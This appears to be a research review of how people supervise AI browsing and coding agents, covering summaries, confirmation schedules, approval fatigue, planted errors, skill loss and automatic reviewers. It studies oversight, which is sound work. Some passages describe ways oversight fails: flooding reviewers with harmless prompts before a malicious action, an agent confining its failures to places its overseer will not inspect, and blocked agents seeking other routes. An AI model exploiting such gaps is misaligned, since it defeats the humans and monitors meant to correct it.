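Chen and colleagues compared four supervision strategies that differed in how they divided the work between user and agent and in how closely the user stayed involved. Agents took fewer problematic actions under the plan-based strategies, but users of these strategies were not correspondingly better at stopping the ones that did occur. A plan may therefore reduce missed errors mainly by making errors less frequent, without helping users catch a larger share of them.

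Interviews suggested that this was partly because stepping in depended on people recognising when their judgement was needed, as well as on the controls they had. For example, when the Lisbon agent selects a rate that gives refunds only as credit, the click looks like dozens of harmless ones. None of the four strategies was best on every subjective rating, and people's trust in the agent depended partly on the context.

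*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) tested user involvement in planning and in execution separately. Its 248 participants worked with a simulated assistant on six tasks, such as paying a credit card bill and booking flights. Some could add, delete, rewrite or split the steps of the plan. Others could approve each action, give feedback on it or choose a different one. The rest could do both or neither.

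Involvement helped users repair flawed plans and fix mistakes in execution, which could improve the results. It also took considerable mental effort and made them less confident in their decisions. In some tasks, their edits made the plan worse.

In a study by He and colleagues, people who edited the assistant's plans were no better at judging which plans to trust than people who did not, possibly because even the flawed plans looked plausible. Trust counted as well placed if a person trusted a plan with the top quality rating or distrusted any other plan. The assistant ran on GPT-3.5, so its mistakes may have differed from those of current agents. But a flawed plan that looks plausible could be at least as misleading when a better model writes it.

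### Three ways to summarise a trace

Several software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) skipped the reasoning their agents displayed because it was too long or took too much attention. A shorter version might help users notice errors, if it keeps the details that reveal them.

In their second Magentic-UI study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues tested three kinds of summary. A flowchart showed the agent's main actions in order. A cited summary briefly explained the answer, with links to screenshots. A checklist listed what had to be true for the answer to be correct, and then the assumptions the agent had made. For the aquarium question, one assumption might be that the family did not live in Washington State.

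Twelve employees of a large technology firm used each summary to judge finished answers. They could respond "yes", "no" or "insufficient information", and the researchers accepted "insufficient information" for some tasks. The full trace was always available.

| Summary | Wrong answers judged correctly | Right answers judged correctly | Average time per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flowchart | 39% | 92% | 6.5 minutes |
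| Citations | 52% | 83% | 6.5 minutes |
| Requirements and assumptions | 65% | 100% | 8.7 minutes |

The checklist did best, but it also took the longest. Each summary came with its own three tasks, two with wrong answers and one with a right answer, so some of the difference may be due to the tasks. The gap between 39 and 65 percent is six answers out of 23. The times are longer than they would be in ordinary use because participants were thinking aloud and writing down their reasons.

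On average, people preferred the checklist to the other displays, although some found it hard to follow without an account of what the agent had done. People rated the full trace best for checking because of its detail, but liked it least overall.

### Why a reasonable process misleads

Participants who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's process seemed reasonable. One wrote "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable" and added that they might have done something similar themselves.

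A reasonable process can still contain a badly executed step. A sensible way to find a room in Lisbon is to search for hotels, filter by price, check the cancellation terms and book. The agent followed these same steps when it searched for December instead of March, so a flowchart of them would not show the error.

How much a reasonable process should reassure someone depends on how often it accompanies right and wrong answers:

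odds of a right answer after looking = odds before × P(looks reasonable, if right) / P(looks reasonable, if wrong)

Suppose an agent is right half the time, and its steps look reasonable in 95 percent of the runs that end in a right answer and 85 percent of those that end in a wrong one. Seeing reasonable steps should then raise the user's confidence in the answer from 50 percent to only about 53 percent. These figures are invented, but they show why a user who treats reasonable steps as strong evidence will be overconfident.

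Seeing the agent's process helps users more when the agent has left out a step. One participant correctly rejected an answer after noticing that the agent had never checked whether a reviewer had a child, a check the task required. A flowchart can reveal a skipped step, but users have to look more closely at the page to find a mistake within a step.

Some people were also reassured that the claims were supported because each had a screenshot, though they did not examine every one. One participant pointed out that citations let a user check only the path the agent took, even though other sources might disagree. Citations may therefore do little to prevent attentional tunnelling.

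### A faster display that raised confidence

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the checklist with the full trace. The checklist marked each requirement with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if the agent could not confirm it, and a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Clicking an item took the user to the relevant text or screenshot, with the important part highlighted.

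Twelve new participants, again from a large technology firm, each checked four answers with this display and four with the ordinary one. Half the answers were wrong. The researchers balanced the tasks across the two displays, so this comparison is fairer than the one between summaries.

| | Ordinary display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| Overall accuracy | 73% | 77% |
| Wrong answers caught | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
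| Right answers rejected | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| Average time when catching an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Confidence when missing an error, out of 7 | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Confidence when accepting a right answer, out of 7 | 5.0 | 4.7 |

The paper reports accuracy, time and confidence. Based on counts calculated from its averages, people caught 54 percent of errors with each display, so the small gain in accuracy came entirely from people rejecting fewer correct answers.

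The change in confidence may be the more serious result. With the ordinary display, people who accepted a wrong answer were 1.4 points less confident than those who accepted a right one, and that doubt could have prompted them to check again. With the new display, people were about equally confident in both cases, so they no longer had that reason to check.

The ticks may have contributed to this. The researchers wrote the checklists by hand but based them on the agent's own account, so they ticked any requirement the agent wrongly reported meeting. Participants also tended to check what was easy to verify, such as arithmetic, and missed errors elsewhere. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) recommends giving users evidence recorded by the system itself, such as screenshots or short video replays. The new display also included screenshots, but the green ticks may have made them seem less worth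 opening.

With only 12 participants, the study could have missed a substantial improvement in accuracy, and even the time saved when catching errors could be due to chance. Participants also had a browser, and many used it to do the task themselves, which may have narrowed the differences in results. At home, people would probably rely more on the display.

It is easier to help people find information in a trace than to help them notice errors. In *AgentGUI* (Zhao, Sohn and colleagues, 2026), eight people answered questions about what research agents had done, such as how long they spent on a step. With a clearer display, people took 90 seconds per question instead of 145 and answered 93 percent correctly instead of 80 percent. But they knew from the questions what to find and roughly where to look, while a traveller checking a booking has to work out what to ask first.

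### When to ask for confirmation

An agent can also help by asking the user to check its work at a better time. Zhou and colleagues found that seven of the eight people in their first study disliked checking only at the end. When people found a problem, they usually went through four stages:

1. Confirmation: the user compares the current result with what they wanted.
2. Diagnosis: if it looks wrong, they inspect the steps in order until they find the first error.
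3. Correction: they tell the agent what to do instead.
4. Redoing: the agent repeats the work from that step onwards.

If the Lisbon agent enters the wrong month at step 2 and the user checks only at the end, the agent has to redo nearly everything. Checking after every step avoids this, but takes up the time the agent was supposed to save. Zhou and colleagues built a model to find the schedule of checks with the lowest expected total time.

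A simplified version shows how it works. Suppose the user checks after every b steps. The expected time for each stretch, not counting the agent's first attempt, is:

c + Σ pᵐ⁻¹(1 − p) × [m × d + (b − m + 1) × r + c], summed over m = 1 to b

p is the chance that the agent gets a step right, and m is the position of the first error. A confirmation takes c seconds, inspecting a step during diagnosis takes d, and redoing a step takes r. This version assumes that the redone steps are correct and leaves out the time to explain the correction.

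In a hypothetical ten-step booking, each step is 90 percent reliable, a confirmation takes 10 seconds, inspecting a step takes 3 seconds, and redoing a step takes 20 seconds.

| Scheduled confirmations | Expected time |
|---|---|
| 1, at the end | 108 seconds |
| 2, after every five steps | 88 seconds |
| 5, after every two steps | 93 seconds |
| 10, after every step | 133 seconds |

Two checks are better than one because they limit how much work an early error can spoil, but with ten checks, users spend more time confirming than they save on redoing work.

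In the full model, each step has its own reliability and times, and the agent can make another mistake when it redoes a step. The model works backwards from the last step to find the best schedule of checks. In simulations of a 16-step task, it placed a check after nearly every step when steps were at most 70 percent reliable, but only one at the end when they were 99 percent reliable. When a few steps were less reliable than the rest, it placed more checks among them.

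Zhou and colleagues then had 48 people monitor a simulated agent that shopped online, edited images and played a cooking game. The model's schedule cut the average task time by 13.5 percent, from 265 seconds when people checked only at the end to 229 seconds. It reduced the time by about 29 percent when the error came early and 2 percent when it came in the middle, but added 4.5 percent when it came late. Thirty-nine participants preferred the extra checks, and most said the checks did not disrupt their work.

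These results are about time and preference, not the share of errors participants caught. Six of each person's seven tasks contained an error, so participants had good reason to look carefully. Shorter stretches might make errors easier to notice because people have fewer steps to check at once, but the experiment doesn't establish this.

The model also assumes that the user's confirmation is correct. If the traveller confirms a page without noticing that it shows December, every step up to that point counts as correct, and any later diagnosis will begin after the mistake. Silent errors are the most likely to cause this problem. Because the model minimises time, it would schedule the same checks for a €6 parking payment as for a €1,000 flight if the steps were equally reliable and took equally long. Zhou and colleagues suggest adding compulsory checks before high-stakes actions.

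### When more prompts mean less oversight

Extra prompts can also make people less careful with each one. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated this with an automatic guard that scores each of a coding agent's actions for risk, then either lets it through or asks a person to review it. The chance that the reviewer catches a dangerous action is:

r = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, ℓ − C))

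In this formula, ℓ is the number of reviews so far and C is how many the person can do before getting tired. If C is 25, the reviewer catches all dangerous actions up to 25 reviews, 60 percent after 45 reviews, and 20 percent from 65 reviews onwards.

Turan applied this to 125 actions, many of them deliberately hard to classify, and varied how many the guard sent for review.

| Reviews before tiring | Safest share to review | Dangerous actions missed at that share | Dangerous actions missed when reviewing everything |
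|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

Reviewing every action was never the safest choice, because too many requests tired the reviewer, who then approved dangerous actions. But when the guard requested review too rarely, it allowed dangerous actions without any human check.

An attacker could exploit this by hiding a malicious action among harmless ones. In the simulation, a guard that asked for approval of 88 percent of routine actions let the attack succeed 40 percent of the time after 50 harmless actions. With a guard that asked for approval of 26 percent, the attack's success rate stayed at zero until there were around 100 harmless actions. A hostile web page might similarly generate many trivial requests before a payment.

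Turan acknowledges that these results follow from the assumption that reviewers get worse with each prompt, and no people took part. The model also assumes that a fresh reviewer is perfect, which is far too generous, since most of the coding testers in Anthropic's study approved a dangerous command even early in a session. The lower rejection rate later in sessions does support the idea that reviewers get worse over time. But the simulated reviewer never recovers, whereas someone who sees a few prompts a week has time to rest between them. The model is therefore most relevant to agents that ask about every login and cookie banner.

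Reducing the number of prompts also requires deciding which actions are risky. Turan had an AI model label the 125 actions while playing different reviewers. As a "pragmatic" reviewer, it labeled 87 of them safe, but as a "cautious" one, it labeled only 45 safe. Real users may not disagree in the same way, but a fixed set of prompts probably won't suit everyone.

### Making people think before they accept

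A different approach, cognitive forcing, makes users think before they accept an AI's output. It is meant to interrupt the habit of judging an AI by its general reputation instead of examining each suggestion.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three such designs with 199 people online. Participants saw a picture of a meal and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with one that was low in carbohydrates but tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and explained them, and it was sometimes wrong. The three designs changed when people saw its suggestion:

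- In one version, people made their own choice first, then saw the suggestion and could change their minds.
- Another made them wait 30 seconds for it.
- In the third, the suggestion stayed hidden until they clicked a button to see it.

Other participants saw the suggestion and its explanation immediately, in some cases with a warning when the AI was uncertain, or worked without AI.

Cognitive forcing significantly reduced how often people followed wrong suggestions, compared with showing the explanation immediately. People still accepted some wrong suggestions when they would have chosen better alone. They gave the worst ratings to the designs that most reduced these mistakes, which they found harder to use and trusted less. A company that chooses designs by customer satisfaction might therefore reject the most effective ones.

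The benefit of cognitive forcing was also larger, on average, for people who enjoy demanding mental work, so it may do less for the users who are least inclined to check.

These designs don't transfer easily to browsing agents. Choosing a meal ingredient takes seconds, but choosing a hotel before seeing the agent's choice would mean doing much of the delegated work. Users already have to wait for an agent, and they tend to spend the time on something else. It might be more practical for the agent to ask a smaller question, such as what the traveller expects a room to cost that weekend, before it reveals the price. Someone who answers "about €250" would have a reason to question a price of €142, but someone with no idea of prices would gain little.

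A more recent experiment, *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues, 2026), applied cognitive forcing to an AI's plans. The 214 participants were given writing tasks based on material such as product reviews, and the AI produced a plan and a draft. Before reviewing the draft, one group answered a question about what the plan assumed, a second answered a question about what would happen if a key step changed, a third answered both, and a fourth answered neither.

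The question about assumptions reduced overreliance the most, without increasing mental load. Asking both questions gave no clear advantage and may even have been harmful. Yet people thought the "what if" question was more helpful, so, as in the meal experiment, users' opinions were a poor guide to which design worked.

Asking about assumptions is also promising for browsing agents, because many silent errors start with one. A plan to book a "refundable" room assumes that the word means money back, and asking about this could reveal the ambiguity before the agent pays. But the question can only help with decisions that are visible in the plan, so it would not reveal that the agent later typed the date in the wrong order. Nobody seems to have tested either kind of cognitive forcing with people supervising a browsing agent.

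### How the designs compare

The studies measured different things, so their results don't produce a ranking. Dashes mark gaps.

| Design | Study | Effect on errors | Time or effort | Confidence, trust or preference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan-based supervision | Chen and colleagues | Fewer problematic actions, without an equal gain in correcting them | – | Trust depended on the context |
| Editing plans and supervising actions | He and colleagues | Helped repair flawed plans and actions, but sometimes made plans worse | High mental effort | Lower confidence, with no better judgement of when to trust |
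| Checklist instead of a flowchart | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | 65% of wrong answers judged correctly, compared with 39%, on different tasks | About 2 minutes longer per task | People preferred the checklist on average |
| Checklist linked to the trace | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Catch rate unchanged at 54% | 41 seconds faster when catching an error | Higher confidence when missing an error |
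| Scheduled confirmations | Zhou and colleagues | – | 13.5% faster | 81% preferred them |
| Fewer approval prompts | Turan | Fewer dangerous actions missed, in a simulation | Fewer reviews | – |
| Delaying or hiding the AI's suggestion | Buçinca and colleagues | People followed fewer wrong suggestions | Harder to use | Lower trust and worse ratings |
| Asking about a plan's assumptions | Ghosh and colleagues | Less overreliance | No increase in mental load | People thought another question was more helpful |

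The gaps in the evidence matter most for designs that save time. A faster check is an improvement only if people catch at least as many errors, and there is no catch rate for scheduled confirmations. Studies also need to measure users' confidence, because a design that leaves people more certain of wrong answers may discourage them from checking again.

Several designs could be combined. For example, a traveller might answer one question about assumptions before the agent starts, then check the dates, terms and total before it pays. Researchers would need to test the combination, since adding a second question did not help in the writing experiment. They would also need to follow people for longer than a single session, because users might learn to click through the question just as they click through approval prompts. None of these experiments tested whether a design gives people enough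 practice to keep their skills.

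## Which designs keep the skill itself in use?

A design can help users catch one error without making them better at finding the next. Suppose the Lisbon agent shows the hotel's cancellation terms in a yellow box before it pays. The traveller reads them, sees that "refundable" means credit, and cancels. The box raises the catch rate, but it gives the traveller no practice at deciding where to look, which is the step where most of the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* went wrong. With an agent that doesn't highlight the terms, the traveller might approve the same booking.

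None of the experiments on plans, summaries and confirmation schedules tested whether these designs preserve skill. To find out, researchers would have to take the design away, wait a few weeks and test people without it.

Mitchell and colleagues similarly distinguish remedies that engage overseers in the moment from those that maintain their skills over time. Their list draws on earlier research, and they did not test the remedies with users of agents. Only some of the remedies involve practice at the task itself.

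| Kind of remedy | Examples | Practice at the task |
|---|---|---|
| Strategic friction | Recording one's own view first, or answering a question before approving | Some, if the user has to work out a view |
| Decision design | Saving approval for actions that need judgement, or reviewing related actions together | Little |
| Behavioural monitoring | Planting errors, or tracking whether reviews get shorter | Some, if people learn from the errors they miss |
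| Training and exercises | Doing the task without AI, or learning which errors to expect | Most |
| Workload and scheduling | Breaks, shifts, and rotation between assisted and unassisted work | Only during unassisted work |
| Role design | Choosing qualified overseers and rewarding careful review | None |

### Doing some tasks by hand

The simplest way to keep a skill in use is to do the task. In *Effects of adaptive task allocation on monitoring of automated systems*, Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy (1996) tested a brief return to manual work in a flight simulator. As in the 1993 experiment on complacency, participants had to catch an automatic system's failures while doing other tasks, and here the system monitored the engines. Every group caught few of the failures in the first 40 minutes. Some participants then did the engine task themselves for ten minutes, and they caught significantly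 more after the automation resumed.

In one version of the experiment everyone took over the task, while in another only people whose monitoring had fallen below a set standard did. Both versions worked. People chosen for a poor score tend to improve anyway, which could explain the result of the selective version but not of the one that included everyone. A browsing agent could copy the selective version by handing back a booking only when a user seems to have stopped checking, which would spare careful users the extra work.

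Forty minutes is too short for the participants to have forgotten how to read an engine display. The manual work probably restored their attention, so the result supports manual work as a remedy for complacency more than for deskilling. The result also covers only the rest of three half-hour sessions.

Aviation regulators recommend practice over much longer periods. *Manual Flight Operations Proficiency* (2017), from the US regulator, the FAA, encourages airlines to let pilots fly by hand when conditions permit, at least periodically for an entire departure and arrival. The captain should decide each time, considering the weather, traffic and fatigue. The European regulator, EASA (2013), reminded airlines to include manual flying in simulator training and, when appropriate, in ordinary flights, but did not require it.

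Pilots still seem to get little practice. RASG-PA's *Manual Flight Operations* (2024), an advisory from a safety group for the Americas, reports that pilots at three large airlines flew by hand for an average of less than five minutes per flight. It also describes Haslbeck and Hoermann's simulator study of 126 pilots, in which short-haul pilots flew an approach by hand more accurately than long-haul pilots. Short-haul pilots take off and land more often, so this fits the idea that regular practice preserves skill, although the two groups also flew different aircraft.

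None of this advice specifies how often people need to practice. The FAA tells airlines to avoid quotas, such as ten hours of hand-flying a month, unless scientific evidence supports them. The right interval for practicing web tasks is also unknown, since Tatel's estimates of skill loss cover only skills that involve movement.

The time lost to practice is easier to work out. Suppose someone delegates 40 tasks a week, each of which takes ten minutes by hand or two minutes to delegate and check. Delegating them all saves 320 minutes a week. Doing one task in ten by hand gives up 32 of those minutes, or about 28 hours a year.

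Those four tasks might provide very little useful practice. If one of the 40 is a hotel booking and the user picks tasks at random, they will book a hotel by hand about once every ten weeks. If one hotel in five adds a fee at checkout, they will see one about once a year. Picking tasks deliberately would work better. Booking one hotel a month by hand, at 30 minutes each, would take six hours a year and provide more than twice as much practice with hotels.

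The user could also have the agent work on the same booking at the same time, then compare the two results before paying for either. Any difference would show that one of them had missed something, so the user would be checking the agent while practicing the skill.

### Fictional bombs in real luggage

Airports keep screeners in practice by inserting prerecorded X-ray images of guns, knives and bombs into the images of passengers' bags. Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues describe this technique, called threat image projection, in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data* (2025). The software typically adds a threat to 1 to 4 percent of bags. A screener who suspects a threat presses a button and learns at once whether the software added it. If so, the screener examines the bag's image again without it. If not, staff search the bag. In the European Union, screeners who miss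 too many of the added threats must have extra training.

Planted threats are meant to help screeners notice rare targets and to measure their performance. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite research by Catchpole and colleagues in which detection rose at airports that adopted the system, compared with airports that did not. Screeners also found the work more engaging. These results are encouraging but not conclusive, because the airports may have differed in other ways.

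Becker and colleagues tested the idea in the laboratory by having students search for a letter T among Ls. Only one display in ten contained a T. When the researchers mixed in 50 extra displays that each contained a T, and gave feedback on each, students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays without raising more false alarms.

However, the benefit depended on what the researchers planted. In another experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When every planted target was a T, they became better at finding Ts but not Os. When the researchers planted one letter four times as often as the other, detection of the common letter rose from 70.5 to 78.9 percent, but detection of the rarer letter did not improve significantly overall. If the same holds for browsing, planting wrong dates would make people better at spotting wrong dates but not wrong refund terms. An agent would have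 to plant many kinds of error, including ones its developers had not yet seen it make.

People may also catch more planted errors simply because they object more often. In *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016), volunteers looked for simulated tumours. With planted tumours, they found more of the real targets than when two people read every image, but they also raised more false alarms. Their d′, a measure of how well they told targets from non-targets, was about the same. Chen and Howe also note that the effect of a burst of frequent targets wears off within a few dozen images, so errors would have to be planted continually.

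Designs that give users feedback also need care. In experiments reported in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026), people who got feedback on every item became more reluctant to report rare targets. Nearly all of the feedback confirmed that no target was present. An agent that reports after each purchase that all went well might have the same effect on its user.

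### Twenty planted errors are too few

Planted errors could also show whether a user's skill is fading, but one person's shopping provides very little data. If someone catches 12 of 20 planted errors, their catch rate is 60 percent, with a 95 percent interval of about 39 to 78 percent, which is too wide to detect a modest decline. The table shows how slowly the estimate improves for a user who delegates 40 tasks a week, one of which contains a planted error.

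| Planted errors | Caught | 95% interval | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 12 | 39–78% | 20 weeks |
| 100 | 60 | 50–69% | About 2 years |
| 400 | 240 | 55–65% | Nearly 8 years |

To have an 80 percent chance of detecting a fall from 60 to 50 percent in the share of planted errors that people catch, researchers would need to plant about 390 errors before the fall and about 390 after it. By the time they had planted that many, the agent and the websites would have changed several times.

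Airports have far more data. Buser and colleagues analysed about 1.2 million planted threats shown to 728 screeners at one European airport over four years, an average of 345 per screener every six months. About 100 per screener were enough for a reliability of 0.7, meaning that 70 percent of the variation in scores reflected real differences between screeners. That is acceptable for comparing groups, but for decisions that affect an individual, such as compulsory retraining, Buser and colleagues recommend at least 0.8, which took 214 planted threats on average.

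Screeners who caught more planted threats were also more likely to catch prohibited items that people tried to carry through the checkpoint in nearly 1,200 covert tests. But the planted threats were easier to find. In an earlier study, screeners thought about a third of the planted images looked unrealistic, and the same images appeared repeatedly. The airport's rising scores may therefore partly reflect familiarity with the test.

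A company that runs a browsing agent could pool results from thousands of users to see whether people who delegate more catch fewer errors on average, though this would not show whether any particular user had declined. The company would also have to count false alarms, where users reject correct bookings. Buser and colleagues could not calculate d′ because the airport system recorded no usable false alarms.

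### A wrong date in someone's own basket

An error planted in a real purchase to test the user must never affect the purchase itself. The agent could show a false date on the approval screen while keeping the correct one in the booking form, much as Anthropic showed its coding testers a dangerous command that did nothing when they approved it. If the user clicks "approve", the agent would reveal the error, show where it was visible and ask again. This takes time, and someone else may book the last room at €142 in the meantime.

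Users would have to agree to this beforehand, and some would reasonably object to an agent that deliberately deceives them. Others might assume that any odd price is a test that the agent will correct. Screeners may also mistakenly assume that a bag is safe once the system indicates that a suspicious item was not planted, according to Buser and colleagues.

Errors of interpretation are also harder to plant than wrong dates. To replace a cash refund with hotel credit, the software has to interpret the terms well enough to detect that the change matters. Software that can do this could warn the user about credit refunds instead. Planted errors would therefore tend to cover the mistakes that software can already detect.

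Alternatively, the agent could occasionally show users a finished booking from a mock website and ask what is wrong with it. Missing an error wouldn't affect a real purchase, but users would know they were being tested and would probably look harder than usual.

Mitchell and colleagues support planting errors, which they call canaries, partly because the method still works when the overseer's judgement has weakened. They would use missed canaries to trigger a break, a change of task or retraining. They also acknowledge that this monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could reuse the data to evaluate staff. Scores also become less trustworthy when people have a reason to raise them. Some airports reward or penalise screeners for their scores on planted images, which gives screeners a reason to learn what those images look like. An employee whose bonus depended on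 catching planted errors could raise their score by rejecting every doubtful booking.

The greater danger for shoppers may be what the company learns about them. A log of planted errors also records which mistakes each person overlooks. Mitchell and colleagues warn that an agent able to predict what its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those places. A company that earns commission on bookings could use the same record to decide which fees to mention. Keeping the results on the user's device would reduce this risk but make them harder to pool.

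### Help that leaves some of the work

An agent can also leave part of each task to the user, so the user practices without setting aside separate time. Each design below exercises a different part of the skill.

| Design | In the Lisbon booking | What the user practises | What the user still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Committing to a view first | The traveller writes down what a room should cost before seeing the agent's choice | Estimating a plausible price | Searching and reading the terms |
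| A shortlist | The agent finds four hotels and the traveller opens their pages to choose one | Comparing prices and terms | Deciding which hotels to rule out |
| Hints | The agent mentions that hotels define "refundable" differently, and the traveller finds this hotel's definition | Finding and interpreting the terms | Realising that the word needs checking |
| Explaining the search | The agent notes that the refund terms were under "rate details" | Remembering how the site is organised | Finding the terms without help |

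Committing to a view has a practical advantage over planted errors because it produces a measurement every time. If the agent records a traveller's price estimates over a year, it can compare them with what rooms cost and show whether the estimates are becoming less accurate. Mitchell and colleagues mention that recorded views could be analysed later, although they propose the method mainly to stop people from anchoring on the agent's answer. The meal experiment by Buçinca and colleagues included this design, but it measured people's reliance on AI during the task, not what they could do weeks later.

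A shortlist is useful only if the user examines it. Someone who always takes the first of four hotels gets no practice, and if the agent searched the wrong month, all four prices will be wrong. People who chose their own path through Chrastil and Warren's virtual maze later found better routes than people who didn't, which suggests that making choices helps people learn. This evidence is indirect, because choosing from a shortlist is much less work than finding the options.

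Hints have the most relevant evidence, but it is mixed. In the Turkish mathematics trial, a plain chatbot lowered students' unaided exam results. A tutoring chatbot that gave hints prevented most of that harm, but its users did no better than students who practised without a chatbot. The experiments by Liu and colleagues are a weaker guide because participants chose whether to ask for hints and took the unaided test only minutes later. The mathematics trial suggests that hints can prevent missed learning, but its students were beginners, so it doesn't show whether hints would preserve a skill that adults already have.

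The argument for explaining a search relies largely on experiments in which drivers and walkers remembered more of a route when their directions mentioned landmarks. Those experiments tested memory, so in a fair test for browsing, users would look for the refund terms on the same site a month later. The test should also include a second site, because knowing where one hotel chain puts its terms may not help with another.

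### Teaching people what to look for

Training could make up for the practice people lose by delegating. Mitchell and colleagues recommend teaching people which errors to expect, how to tell fluent output from correct output, how to weigh a claim against outside evidence, and how to recognise when their own attention is fading. A short course for users of browsing agents might cover reversed dates, late fees, lists shaped by commissions, and words with more than one meaning.

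The measured benefit of any such course depends heavily on when people are tested. In the older meta-analysis by Arthur and colleagues, people lost about one standard deviation of a newly trained skill within a week without practice, so a test on the day of the course would be a poor measure of what they remember when they next book a hotel. After getting feedback, the programmers in *Looks Fine to Me* nearly doubled the share of silent errors they fixed, but they did so in the same session. Pimentel's students became better at judging websites after a course in source-checking, and a later test would show whether they still left a page to find out who was behind it.

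Aviation already has a better-designed trial. Mengelkoch and colleagues taught people with no flying experience to fly a simulator by instruments, then retested them after four months without practice. A similar trial for browsing could teach half of its participants about typical agent errors, then ask everyone to oversee an agent one day, one month and six months later. Some of the errors should be of kinds the course did not cover. Otherwise researchers could not tell better judgement from a memorised list, and agents may soon make mistakes that are not on it.

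Retraining may not take long. RASG-PA cites research in which pilots regained much of their flying skill within minutes of starting to practise again. If web skills return as quickly, a reminder just before an expensive booking might do more than a course months earlier. The reminder would help only people who once had the skill.

### Who would choose the slower agent?

Practice takes effort, which people use agents to avoid. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that users may dislike systems that reduce overreliance. The benefit is also hard to see, because the errors users avoid by keeping their skill are ones they would otherwise never have noticed. A company that returns one task in ten to its customers will look worse in a trial week than a rival that doesn't. It might make practice an optional setting, but the people who turn it on are likely to be the careful ones who need it least.

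Employers have stronger reasons to act. A firm whose staff book travel or buy supplies through agents pays for the errors they miss, and it can schedule paid time for them to do these tasks without agents. Mitchell and colleagues suggest that such firms stop rewarding staff for the volume of work they approve, and that the person who checks an agent's output not be the one who benefits from approving it. A shopper booking a room for themselves can't separate these roles, because no one else checks the booking.

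Even where an organisation wants people to practise, its other rules can discourage them. Airlines analyse flight data for deviations, and RASG-PA asks them to dispel pilots' fear that hand-flying will lead to punishment. It also recommends tolerating more variation while pilots build their skill. An office that counts every slow booking against its staff would discourage practice in the same way.

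Regulation can overcome some of this reluctance. Airport screeners have little choice about planted threats or retraining, because governments set the rules and a missed bomb endangers other people. A wrongly booked hotel room mostly harms the person who booked it, so compulsory practice for shoppers would be hard to justify.

Developers who train agents on users' approvals have one commercial reason to keep those users attentive, since they need to know which approvals are reliable. Mitchell and colleagues argue that developers should check approval signals against independent measures of oversight quality. One such measure is whether users catch planted errors, such as a December booking for a March trip. Users who approve these errors are a poor source of training data. However, a developer could give less weight to careless users' approvals without making those users more careful.

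## Do users still need these skills as agents and automatic checks improve?

Staying in practice takes time, and people have let other skills lapse without much regret. Automatic reviewers already stop many more dangerous commands than people do when clicking through approval prompts, and other software can check whether an agent finished a web task. These checks work best when they can compare the result with a fact, and are much weaker when the result is wrong because it misses a preference the user never stated. The user will often bear the consequences of such mistakes.

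### The case for letting the skills go

Few people who rely on a calculator can still do long division quickly by hand, and it rarely matters. Satellite navigation may have weakened some drivers' sense of where they are, but they usually still reach their destination. By the same reasoning, once agents stop missing the cleaning charges that hotels add at checkout, knowing about those charges is no longer worth the effort.

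Agents are also improving quickly. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the length of task AI can complete half the time, measured by how long the task would take a person, has doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in November 2026 that this length was now doubling about every 3.6 months on largely software tasks. If agents' errors become rare enough, users will miss fewer of them even if they catch a smaller share.

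Software can also read every step of a trace, which few people will do. Wang and colleagues examined 95 failed runs by teams of agents, some of which browsed the web. In 72 percent of the runs, something in the record contradicted the error before the run failed, and in 88 percent of those cases no agent acted on it. A separate checker might have found the problem in those roughly 60 runs by reading the record. An AI model annotated the runs, so these figures are rough.

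Finally, users don't have to catch an error before the agent acts if they can undo it later. An agent could book only rooms with free cancellation, or wait an hour before paying. Consumers in the EU can usually withdraw from an online purchase within 14 days without giving a reason, but that right doesn't cover a hotel room booked for particular dates. And a traveller who discovers the December booking in March has missed any deadline for cancelling it.

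The comparison with calculators fits some parts of the Lisbon booking, such as adding up fees or converting a date, but it fits the booking as a whole poorly. A calculator is almost never wrong, and 17 × 23 has the same answer for everyone. Browsing agents still fail often, and two travellers who type the same request may want different rooms.

### What automatic reviewers stop

The coding tools Claude Code, in its auto mode, and Cursor, with its Auto-review feature, replace most approval prompts with an AI model that checks actions before they run. Anthropic says that in auto mode the agent can read files, and edit those in the project, without review. The reviewing model checks most other actions, such as system commands and web requests, and blocks those it classifies as destructive, insecure or beyond what the user authorised. It receives the user's messages and the agent's actions but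 not the agent's explanations, which might lead it to allow something harmful.

A blocked agent usually tries another way. After three blocks in a row or 20 in a session, auto mode goes back to asking the user about each action.

Cursor's reviewer can also open files to see what a command would do. Gomes and McPeak report in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that it blocks about 4 percent of the actions it reviews, and that users are interrupted at least once in about 7 percent of chats. They don't report what share of harmful actions it misses, so the figures show that it rarely interrupts people but not how much harm it prevents.

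Anthropic reported that auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands shown to its coding testers, who rejected only 13.6 percent. The testers caught only 6 of the 116 commands that auto mode allowed, so using both checks would have raised the share blocked by less than one percentage point over auto mode alone. This is strong evidence against relying on routine approval prompts, but weaker evidence about people who check carefully, because these testers approved nearly everything.

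Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI security, agreed that auto mode was better than constant prompts. But he pointed out that 11 percent of the dangerous commands would still have run, and he wanted more independent confirmation of Anthropic's safety results.

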